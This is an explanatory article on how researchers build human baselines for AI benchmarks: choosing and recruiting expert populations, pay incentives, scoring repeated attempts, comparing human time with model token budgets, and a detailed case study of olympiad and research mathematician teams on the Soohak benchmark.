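# Human baselines for AI benchmarks: assembling expert teams and comparing their time with model tokens

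## What a human baseline is and what it is used for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to find out what AI systems can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as measuring sticks that work like standardized tests. A human baseline is the score or working time that a described group of people achieves on a benchmark's tasks under stated conditions. These people are called baseliners, and the kind of training and experience they represent, such as that of an olympiad medallist or a research mathematician, is called their reference profile.

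Most benchmark results are percentages, which are hard to interpret on their own. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SOOHAK* that Google's Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the eleven models they tested, averaged 30.4% on the Challenge problems of their mathematics benchmark, which are at graduate level or close to research. That is a poor result if any good mathematics student could solve those problems in an afternoon, but a remarkable one if few mathematicians could solve them outside their own specialty. The score is also low partly because the organisers admitted a problem from their submission system to the Challenge set only if every large open model on a screening panel had failed it.

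Judging a benchmark score like a school mark, where 30% is a fail, can be badly misleading, as *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) shows. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists and builds AI benchmarks, gave 12 licensed accountants simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark, and they averaged about 37%. A model that scored 40% on these tasks would have beaten the accountants' average, but someone who knew only the model's score would be unlikely to guess that.

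*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who have a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why and to give another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

### Difficulty, comparison and unit

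Researchers collect human baselines to show how hard tasks are, to support a claim that a model matches or exceeds people, or to provide a unit of measurement. A baseline designed for one purpose often works poorly for the others.

The most modest use of a human baseline is to show how difficult a benchmark is, which is why Son and colleagues gave a sample of their problems to teams of olympiad medallists and researchers. A baseline can also show that people can do the tasks at all. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) required this for *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level on first sight. The foundation therefore states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while leading models scored under 1% at the time (March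 2026). The 100% means that at least two people solved each game, so a game that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify, and no one person need have solved them all.

A baseline must meet a higher standard when it is used to claim that a model matches or exceeds people, because the choice of people can decide whether the claim holds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses "superhuman" for scores above the average human accuracy, without settling which people the average should cover. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already examined how the human figures for language benchmarks were obtained. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that the human sample is often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators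 or crowd workers.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools. The human sample would be demographically representative adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the result would be the percentage of them whom the system outperforms. This baseline suits a study of general cognitive abilities, but it would be useless for research mathematics, where nearly everyone in such a sample would score close to zero.

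Mercor's study made this kind of comparison. Claude Opus 5 got full marks in all 20 attempts at the study's four tasks, while the accountants, who averaged about five and a half years' experience, scored from 0% to about 90%. This is good evidence that the model beat these accountants on these tasks. Barton does not conclude that accountants are replaceable, and the study's details support his caution. The task writers were trying to stump models, so the tasks came to include many hidden requirements that build on one another, and overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and had not worked before with the company whose books they were closing. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

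Researchers can also express a result in units of human effort. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates a single capability score for each model from many benchmarks, acknowledges that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. Hours are easier to understand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled professional needs as the unit in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays software, machine-learning and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks as fast as they can, and labels each task with the geometric mean of the successful times. METR uses these labels to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a human two hours in a fraction of that time. Romero and colleagues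 consider this kind of scale a more meaningful basis for comparison, but add that the engineers whose times it uses are also a narrow sample.

Human baselines can also use units other than time. The ARC Prize Foundation counts moves and squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, so a model that takes 100 moves on a level where the human baseline is 10 earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

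### One set of problems, three baselines

An invented example shows how far apart the three purposes pull. A benchmark has ten mathematics problems, and a model solves three of them.

Researchers who want to show that a benchmark's problems are hard but fair would look for the strongest solvers they can get, perhaps eight specialists in the relevant fields, and give them a week, a library and permission to talk to each other. They would record only which problems at least one specialist solved. If the specialists solve nine of ten problems and the model solves three, the researchers know that the model is well short of what people can reach, and they check the unsolved problem for a mistake.

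This would not show that the model is worse than a mathematician, since no single mathematician solved nine problems and the model had neither a week nor colleagues. To compare the model with people, researchers have to choose a population beforehand, say doctoral students in mathematics, and draw 40 of them at random instead of inviting the best. Each student works alone on all ten problems, with the same instructions and tools as the model. Suppose they average 2.4 problems and 26 of the 40 solve two or fewer. The model then outperforms 65% of the group. But the 40 students may well have solved eight of the ten problems between them, and the same result would count as a defeat if the model were compared with that total.

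Expressing the problems in working time requires baseliners who will mostly succeed, because a failed attempt yields no completion time. They work separately, know that speed counts, and have a time limit long enough for most of them to finish. If three of them solve problem 3 in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 40 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 47, because the slowest time affects it more. Suppose the model's three successes are the problems that take people 15, 25 and 40 minutes, and that it fails everything longer than an hour. Adding twenty harder problems, all of which the model fails, would lower its score from 30% to 10% but would not change the times of the problems it can solve.

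A single session would not serve all three purposes well, although it would be cheaper. A week of joint work doesn't show how long each person worked, and a session under time pressure understates what people can solve.

### Scoring repeated attempts

A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so evaluators often run several attempts at each problem. Two summaries are common. With N problems and k attempts at each:

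avg@k = (number of correct attempts) ÷ (N × k)

pass@k = (number of problems with at least one correct attempt) ÷ N

Here is a model that makes three attempts at each of the ten invented problems:

| Problems | Correct attempts per problem | Contribution to avg@3 | Contribution to pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 each | 1 each |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 each | 1 each |
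| 6 to 10 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 10 of 30 | 3.33 of 10, or 33% | 5 of 10, or 50% |

On the Soohak Challenge problems, Gemini-3-Pro's avg@3 is 30.4% and its pass@3, calculated from the same answers, is 44.1%. A person who sits a test once gets one chance at each problem, so avg@k is the closer match to an individual's score. Using pass@k gives the model k chances and assumes that somebody can tell which of the k answers is right.

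Evaluators sometimes collect more attempts than the k they want to report. For a problem with n attempts, c of them correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For problem 4 in the table, with n = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives 1/3 at k = 1, 2/3 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3. At k = 1 it always reduces to c/n, so avg@3 is also an estimate of pass@1. The formula goes back to Chen and colleagues' paper on OpenAI's Codex model, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that it assumes independent attempts. A model that learns its first answer was wrong before it tries again breaks that assumption.

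A model can score high on either measure and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

### Clocks and tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Many current models also write out intermediate working before they answer, and the tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers who use its models through the programming interface cannot see these tokens, but the tokens take up space in the context window (the text the model can take into account at once) and OpenAI charges for them as output. *How are reasoning tokens,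 cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 output tokens.

A token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may use on one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute count input, output and reasoning tokens towards the budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Other evaluators limit only the output, or the number of turns.

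The budget is one way to limit test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between following a single long line of reasoning, generating several complete answers from which one is chosen by a vote or a checker, and searching through partial answers while dropping unpromising ones. They object to treating these methods as interchangeable just because the budget is the same.

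Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of an attempt, for both people and models. Person-minutes are wall-clock minutes multiplied by the number of people, so five people working together for an hour use 60 wall-clock minutes and 300 person-minutes.

The main difficulty in comparing people with models is that people's work is limited by time and models' work by tokens. In the Soohak study, people had a nominal 4.5 hours for the whole set of problems, while models had a default limit of 16,384 tokens per problem. Son and colleagues warn that the two limits are not directly comparable. A time limit covers everything a person does in the session, including silent thought, typing and lunch, but a quick thinker can try more ideas within it. A token budget limits how much text the model processes, but not how long the work takes. The same tokens take longer on a slower computer,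 and a program the model has started can run for an hour without using any tokens until the model reads the output. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, but it publishes no exact times because these vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it. McFadyen and colleagues liken a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The comparison is fair in that a person or a model may fail only because the limit was too tight, but it gives no way to work out how many tokens would be as restrictive as an hour.

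## Choosing and recruiting the people

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to decide which population the baseline should represent. That decision limits what they can claim if a model scores higher, and they cannot correct it afterwards, because no adjustment can make the scores of 12 accountants representative of the public.

| Reference population | What a higher model score supports | What it does not support |
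|---|---|---|
| General public | The model outperforms a typical adult, or a stated percentage of adults | It can do the work of someone trained for the task |
| Skilled professionals | It outperforms people who do this kind of work for a living | It outperforms people who specialise in this problem or know this project |
| Specialists in the exact field | It outperforms people whose training fits the task | Nobody could do better |
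| The best in the world | It outperforms the strongest people known, on these tasks and under these conditions | It outperforms them at the rest of their work |

Even the general public is hard to define. Romero and colleagues call the whole world population an ideal reference, but note that it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI system may match it more easily than it would match healthy, educated adults. Burnell and colleagues use a sample of educated adults. A system above the median on all ten of the abilities they list matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in it. They add that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability, so even a 99th-percentile result is weak evidence of how a system compares with the best people in the world.

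The word "expert" is just as loose. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested AI agents on computer-based tasks from molecular biology. Its baseliners needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming. They averaged only 20% on a task involving programming a laboratory robot, and every model tested beat the median baseliner. But the entry requirements did not include experience with such robots, so the result supports a claim about biologists who can program. A laboratory automation specialist might have done much better. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental outcomes, reduces this problem by matching each baseliner's expertise to the subfield of the question.

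Researchers can also set a higher bar by using the best attempt instead of the average. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 AI researchers for eight machine-learning research tasks, had at least two people attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. By their measure, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experimental computing time to reach the same score. That is a strong result against capable people, but the baseline was the best of about three specialists per task, not the best in the world. With ten people per task from the same population, the best attempt would probably have been better.

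If no single population is the obvious choice, researchers can report baselines for several. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, has three baseline groups of 12 people each: high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers.

### Two older baselines: MATH and GPQA

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. For a rough human comparison, they gave six university students the same 20 problems, chosen at random from the test set. The students had one hour and had to calculate by hand. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, one who was indifferent to it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The other two solved 18 each; one had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest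 for school students, and the other had attended the US national olympiad several times.

The resulting range of 40% to 90% is easy to overinterpret. Six volunteers with such different backgrounds don't represent students in general, and their average of about 72% doesn't describe any particular group. The gold medallist's 90% doesn't show the limit of what a gold medallist can solve, because all the errors were small arithmetic slips made at a pace of three minutes per problem. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. The small number of problems adds more uncertainty, since 18 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true score on the whole benchmark anywhere from about 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval).

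None of this mattered much in 2021, when the models in the study scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Extrapolating from those scores, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%, the score of the student who disliked mathematics. Models have since far exceeded that score. The hardest problems in MATH resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On the 2025 exam, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 99.5% with a Python interpreter, according to *Riemann-Bench* (2026), and Google DeepMind's Gemini with Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A baseline of six people and 20 problems was enough to show that models were far below human performance, but it was far too coarse to show when they reached it.

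GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has two human baselines. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) restates the figures. Specialists who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, which was better than the skilled non-specialists but far behind the specialists.

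Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That score is not comparable with the specialists' 65%, which was measured on the full set. The specialists' own answers on Diamond cannot serve as a baseline either. A question entered the subset only if both specialists who checked it had answered correctly, so their score there is 100% by construction. A fair comparison on Diamond requires specialists who had no part in choosing the questions.

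### Finding people and checking their skill

METR's time-horizon work is a useful example of recruitment because both METR and its critics have described it in detail. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) quotes the rules for HCAST, the largest of METR's collections of software tasks. METR recruited primarily through its employees' professional networks, and the recruits typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 140 recruits made 563 attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the baseliners averaged about five years of relevant experience and that the software engineers had more than the machine-learning and security specialists.

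Recruiting through a personal network is quick, and somebody can usually vouch for the recruit, but it tends to produce people who resemble the staff. Liu and colleagues used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and checked résumés. Other researchers use Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants for online studies. Hundreds of people can take part in a short time, but much of what they say about themselves is hard to verify. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) recruited over 500 participants, mostly through Prolific, and screened out about 90% of applicants with attention checks and competence tests. Such screening probably makes the group more able, but the baseline then describes the people who passed, not the whole profession.

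Experience and degrees are indirect evidence of skill. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, required its task writers to have at least four years in the occupation, and added a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) interviewed recruits, then gave them a paid assessment of one to two hours on writing prompts and marking schemes. That makes sense for people who will build a benchmark, but baseliners should instead solve a sample problem of the kind they will face, one that does not appear in the benchmark. The organisers should fix the pass mark in advance, because moving it later would let them raise or lower the human score.

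Preparation can also change which population a baseliner represents. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each researcher to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review. During this preparation, the researchers had only a high-level summary of the problem they would later work on. This makes the baseliners more like people already working on the topic. METR's baseliners, by contrast, start with little or no background on the task.

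### Pay, conflicts of interest and consent

Specialists are expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of a human attempt at $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour. The form of payment also affects how people work. Liu and colleagues paid $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours, so a baseliner who was stuck had a reason to hand in something.

METR's job advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus two bonuses. The success bonus is $50 times the average number of hours baseliners take on the task, and the speed bonus, which goes to the fastest successful baseliner, is $100 times that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, the bonuses are $200 and $400. Witkin objects that anyone who does not expect to be the fastest earns more by working slowly. Kwa and colleagues write that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly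 or give up early so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Both effects could occur in the same study, so that some successful attempts take longer than they need to and some contractors fail tasks they could have done.

Developers can avoid conflicts of interest by recruiting baseliners who did not work on the tasks, since anyone who wrote or reviewed a task already knows what a good answer looks like. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional services work, used experts who had neither created nor reviewed the tasks they attempted, and SciPredict kept its baseliners separate from the experts who built the benchmark. METR's staff attempted tasks to confirm that they were possible, and Kwa and colleagues excluded those attempts from the human figures, though they used METR employees as baseliners for the shortest tasks, which take under a minute. *STREAM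 (ChemBio)* requires developers to disclose when all the experts come from a single research group.

Baseliners also need to know what they are agreeing to. AwarenessBench obtained written consent and gave participants a sheet that stated the expected length (at most five hours), recommended regular breaks and listed the permitted aids. Consent should also cover any plans to record screens, publish individual scores or forbid participants to discuss the problems. Elite baseliners are difficult to keep anonymous. Very few people have won three IMO gold medals, so a score published under that description may identify the person.

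### How strong is METR's pool?

One objection to METR's baseliners is that better engineers would be faster, which would make the tasks look shorter and reduce the models' time horizons. In a note METR published on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors agrees that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the maintainers took to fix real problems in one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. Witkin concludes that METR's human times are inflated, possibly by a lot, and that this also inflates its estimates of what models can do.

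This comparison is weaker evidence about skill than it looks, because the maintainers already knew the code, while the contractors and the AI agents were seeing it for the first time. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context. The baseline is reasonable when described that way, but attributing the same times to "humans", or to professionals on their own projects, overstates what a model can replace.

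Witkin's complaint about sample size is harder to answer. The 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks average about three per task, and many are by the same people. METR replies in its note that the main result is the growth trend, and that errors in the human times have little effect on it because task lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. Witkin expects specialists to save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, so baselines from specialists would show slower growth in time horizons. METR maintains that even errors related to task length would not change the trend much, but concedes that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. The most direct way to test this would be to give a sample of the long tasks to a second, stronger group.

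### Baseliners who use AI

If a baseliner secretly asks a chatbot for the answers, the human baseline partly measures another model. Suppose 18 of 20 people work without AI and score 40% each, while the other two use a model and score 90% each. The average rises only from 40% to 45%. But if the researchers use the best attempt as their baseline, it rises from 40% to 90%, and a model that scores 60% will seem much worse than the best human even though it beat everyone who worked without AI. In a timed study, undeclared AI use would usually make the tasks seem to take people less time than they do.

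There is good evidence that some online participants use AI to answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers consistent with AI assistance or other outside help, despite measures to deter it, and these participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory found evidently AI-written responses in up to 45% of submissions.

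Other estimates are much lower. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of the 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers they had used a language model in some of their survey work. The rate in any one study could be much lower, since these users may not use a model every time.

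These figures come from online surveys and crowd work, so they don't give a rate for hired mathematicians or engineers. Specialists recruited by name have a reputation to protect, but the temptation to use a model is greater when it can solve a problem that they cannot.

Participants need, at the least, a specific instruction not to use AI. Son and colleagues prohibited language models in the Soohak sessions but allowed internet search, so they also had to ask participants to avoid AI-assisted search features. Giving participants the same web access as GPQA's outsiders would be difficult today without also giving them some access to AI.

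METR records baseliners' screens and audio for manual review, and Kwa and colleagues removed attempts that involved disallowed AI tools. Liu and colleagues used Upwork's screenshot feature and compared submissions with answers generated by models. That comparison works better on long pieces of work than on a single number, because a correct number looks the same whether a person or a model produced it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) disabled copying and pasting and ran a detector for AI-written text, but warns that such detectors can be unreliable. For a small group of specialists, a supervised session is probably safer than any of these methods.

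Researchers can also permit AI use and describe the baseline accordingly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) told its 424 participants that they could use AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. Its baseline is for people working with AI, so it shouldn't be used as evidence of what people can do alone. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an AI agent wrote the code for both people and models, but the human baseliners had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help.

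A ban on AI also affects who is willing to take part. METR (2026) tried to repeat an earlier experiment in which open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. This time, more developers declined to participate because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, but it considers the developers' higher expectations of AI the main cause.

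That experiment measured productivity, but a baseline that bans AI has the same problem. The people who accept the ban may be those who use AI least, and regular users who accept it may be out of practice at working alone. An unaided baseline collected in 2026 could therefore differ from one collected in 2023 even if the researchers used the same recruitment rules. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay to improve compliance. Researchers can at least ask how often each person normally works with AI and report the answers alongside each person's qualifications.

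## Olympiad medallists and research mathematicians on the same problems

The experts for a mathematics baseline can be contest medallists or research mathematicians. Son and colleagues gave both groups the same problems in their Soohak study of May 2026, and the best student teams did better than the researchers.

Soohak, Korean for "mathematics", consists of the 340 Challenge problems and 99 Refusal problems. Each Refusal problem contains a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing assumption, that the solver has to point out. A companion set, Soohak-Mini, has 702 easier problems, from high-school olympiad to early graduate level. Thirty-eight faculty members, 25 doctoral students or postdocs, and five students with IMO medals wrote the Challenge problems. The South Korean government paid about $550,000 for the project because it needed a fair test for a competition between teams building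 national AI models.

The problems range from olympiad puzzles to research mathematics, so Son and colleagues judged that testing people of one background could not show how hard they are. They assembled five teams with different backgrounds, hoping that the gaps between them would show which kinds of expertise raise scores on the benchmark. Varied teams are less necessary for a narrower benchmark such as *PhysElite* (2026), which consists of olympiad-level physics problems and uses only students as baseliners. Their score of 48.5%, which takes the best human answer to each problem, is fairly easy to interpret because the problems are all of the kind the students train for.

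### Five teams and 79 problems

Each Soohak team had five members.

| Team | Background | Contest results or qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | Computer science students with olympiad experience | IMO: 2 bronze, 7 honourable mentions. European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad: 1 bronze. Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO): 1 bronze |
| B | Mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience | IMO: 1 silver. APMO: 1 bronze. World Mathematics Team Championship: 1 gold. Korean Mathematical Society (KMS): 1 gold, 1 silver |
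| C | Mathematics students with IMO gold medals | IMO: 2 gold, 1 silver. APMO: 1 bronze, 1 honourable mention. KMS: 2 gold. International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC): 2 gold, 1 bronze |
| D | Mathematics students with more of a programming background | KMS: 1 silver. Korean Olympiad in Informatics: 1 silver, 2 bronze. ICPC: 1 silver, 1 bronze. Winner of the SIMC 2.0 mathematics challenge |
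| E | Researchers | Five PhDs in mathematics and computer science; most had published mathematical research |

The table counts awards rather than people. Team A's eleven awards belong to five people, some of whom must have competed several times. Team B has one IMO medal, so at most one of its members is an IMO medallist. Only team C is close to being a team of olympiad medallists in the usual sense.

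The teams worked on 79 problems, of which 49 were easier and 30 came from the Challenge set. Son and colleagues deliberately included a high share of Challenge problems because a few would not reliably separate people at PhD level. These problems come from narrow subfields, and even strong solvers' results on them vary a lot. The session had a nominal limit of 4.5 hours, the time an IMO contestant gets for three problems. Participants could write programs, use computer algebra systems and search the internet, but could not use language models. They received $340, or about $76 an hour.

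Only the final answer counted. A team received no credit for a sound argument with a slip in the last line, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer beyond the time spent on it. Each model attempted the same 79 problems once.

The sessions were not fully standardised. Some participants shared a room and others worked alone. Son and colleagues had the impression that those in shared rooms were more engaged.

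### What the teams solved

Team B did best, with 30 correct answers (38.0%), followed by team C with 25 (31.6%). The other three teams, including the researchers, scored lower. Combined coverage, the share of problems that at least one team solved, was 50.6% (40 problems), only ten problems more than team B solved alone.

Several models beat team B, but only Gemini-3-Pro beat the combined total of the five strong teams. It solved 48 of the short-answer problems (60.8%) with a single attempt at each, while the teams' total came from one session. Models have improved a great deal since. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in April and May 2026. Five leading models, each making a single attempt per question, left 41 unsolved. Further runs, including some with two slower models that reason at greater length, reduced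 that to two. Gemini-3-Pro's lead over the Soohak teams is now mainly of historical interest, but the human scores are still useful evidence about how to choose baseliners.

Teams B and C organised their work differently. Team B divided the problems among its members and had them check each other's answers. Team C's members worked in parallel and competed with one another. A team's score is the product of how much it attempts and how often it is right:

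score = (attempted ÷ 79) × (correct ÷ attempted)

| | Attempted | Correct | Accuracy on attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | 38 | 30 | 79% | 38.0% |
| Team C | 44 | 25 | 57% | 31.6% |

Team C tried six more problems and got fewer right. The extra attempts can't account for the whole difference in accuracy, because even if all six failed, the team got only 25 of the other 38 right (66%). Team B's cross-checking may have caught the kinds of mistakes that team C handed in. Team C may also have chosen harder problems. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

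Both teams left a large part of the test blank, 41 problems for team B and 35 for team C. Son and colleagues observed that people tended to avoid long problems full of notation, even when these were not especially difficult, so the blanks are not good evidence that the problems were too hard. They also observed that models put in about the same effort whatever the length, which probably explains some of the models' advantage.

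### Why the researchers scored lower

Son and colleagues attribute the researchers' result to a mismatch with the task's format, not to a gap in ability. They say the likely reasons are that a 4.5-hour limit favours people who have trained to find short solutions, and that a broad set of problems gives little advantage to someone who knows one field deeply.

Two published sample problems illustrate this. One, from Soohak-Mini, asks for f(1), where f is a polynomial satisfying f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30 for every real x. If f had degree 2 or more, its leading coefficient c would have to equal 2c by the first equation, which is impossible because c is not zero. So f(x) = ax + b, and substituting this into the first equation gives a = 5 and b = 5. These values also satisfy the second equation, so f(1) = 10. Contest students practise this kind of argument for years. Any research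 mathematician could find it too, but probably not as quickly.

The other sample, from the Challenge set, concerns the Brieskorn sphere Σ(3,5,49), a three-dimensional space. The solver has to find the smallest number of copies of a standard four-dimensional space that must be joined together for Σ(3,5,49) to fit smoothly inside. The contributor thought a solution would probably require skilled work with Kirby diagrams, which topologists use to describe four-dimensional spaces, and strengthening a known proof in a way that, as far as the contributor knew, no one had published. A specialist in four-dimensional topology has a large advantage on this problem, but a number theorist with a PhD has hardly any over a good undergraduate, and a team of five researchers covers only a few specialisms.

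Judging by the make-up of the benchmark, the 79 problems probably included many more of the first kind. Son and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the problems by type. If the 49 easier problems were typical of Soohak-Mini and the 30 hard ones were typical of the Challenge set, about 35 of the 79 were in olympiad style, 21 were standard undergraduate material, and only 23 were at graduate level or beyond. The subjects are also uneven. Of the 1,141 problems in the full collection, 269 are in number theory but only eight are in partial differential equations, a very large research field. On average, a random sample of 79 would contain about 19 problems in number theory and about half a problem in partial differential equations.

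The answer format may have hurt the researchers too. The benchmark relies on single whole-number answers, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that this favours subfields where such answers are natural. Much of higher mathematics consists of proofs, constructions and counterexamples, and the Soohak teams got no credit for these.

*Riemann-Bench* shows that researchers can solve very hard problems when they work in their own field and have enough time. Its 25 problems come from their authors' own research and routinely took those authors weeks. A specialist estimated that one sample problem would take 40 to 50 hours from scratch, about ten times as long as the whole Soohak session. Each problem entered the benchmark only after two experts in the relevant area had solved it independently. The experts' success is not a human baseline, because the organisers revised or dropped any problem that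 failed this check.

This makes a format mismatch plausible, but it does not rule out an ability gap. Nobody tested the researchers with a week to work, and even then they might have scored below the best undergraduates, since most of the problems were probably outside their fields. An easier first test would be to split each team's score by problem type. If the format explains the gap, the researchers should be furthest behind on the olympiad-style problems and should catch up, or even lead, on the graduate ones.

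The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* concludes from the human results that Soohak primarily measures competitive mathematics under time pressure. That describes the human session fairly, but the time pressure came from the 4.5-hour limit, which the models did not have. Speed would matter much less on the same problems with a longer limit.

### Did contest training make the difference?

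Son and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the teams' ranking: "Contest training, not research experience, drives performance." Their evidence is that the two teams combining olympiad experience with an undergraduate mathematics education came first and second. Team A also had plenty of olympiad experience but did worse, which they take as a sign that sustained training in pure mathematics gives a further advantage.

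The first difficulty is that team B's lead over team C is small. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.380 × 0.620 ÷ 79 + 0.316 × 0.684 ÷ 79) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points, and the lead is only 6.3. This is a rough calculation, because both teams worked on the same problems. A better comparison uses only the problems that exactly one of the two teams solved. All five teams together solved 40 problems, so B and C must have at least 15 solved problems in common (30 + 25 − 40). That leaves at most 15 that B solved and C did not, against 10 the other way round. If each of those 25 problems had been equally likely to go to either team, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time. The most favourable case for B is that it solved everything C solved and five more. Chance would produce a split of five to nil, in one direction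 or the other, about 6% of the time. So even on the most generous reading, the scores don't establish that B was the better team.

Giving the teams more problems would settle whether one particular five-person team is better than another, but comparing profiles requires more teams, and there was only one per profile. If the five teams had finished in a random order, the two olympiad-trained mathematics teams would have taken the top two places one time in ten. Their result is weak evidence for a general claim about training, particularly since the explanation may have come after the result.

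Among these three teams, more success at the IMO did not go with a higher score either. Team B, with one IMO silver, beat team C, which had two golds and a silver. Team A had nine IMO awards, more than any other team, and finished behind both. Contest training could still matter, since an IMO medal is only one sign of it and all of team B's listed credentials are contest results.

The teams also differed in ways unrelated to their profiles. Son and colleagues report that undergraduate teams that used computational tools more actively tended to do better, and that how a team divided its work seemed to affect both its speed and its accuracy. With the differences between rooms, there are at least three alternative explanations for the ranking of only five teams. For example, Team B might have won because its members checked each other's work, which the research mathematicians could have done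 just as well.

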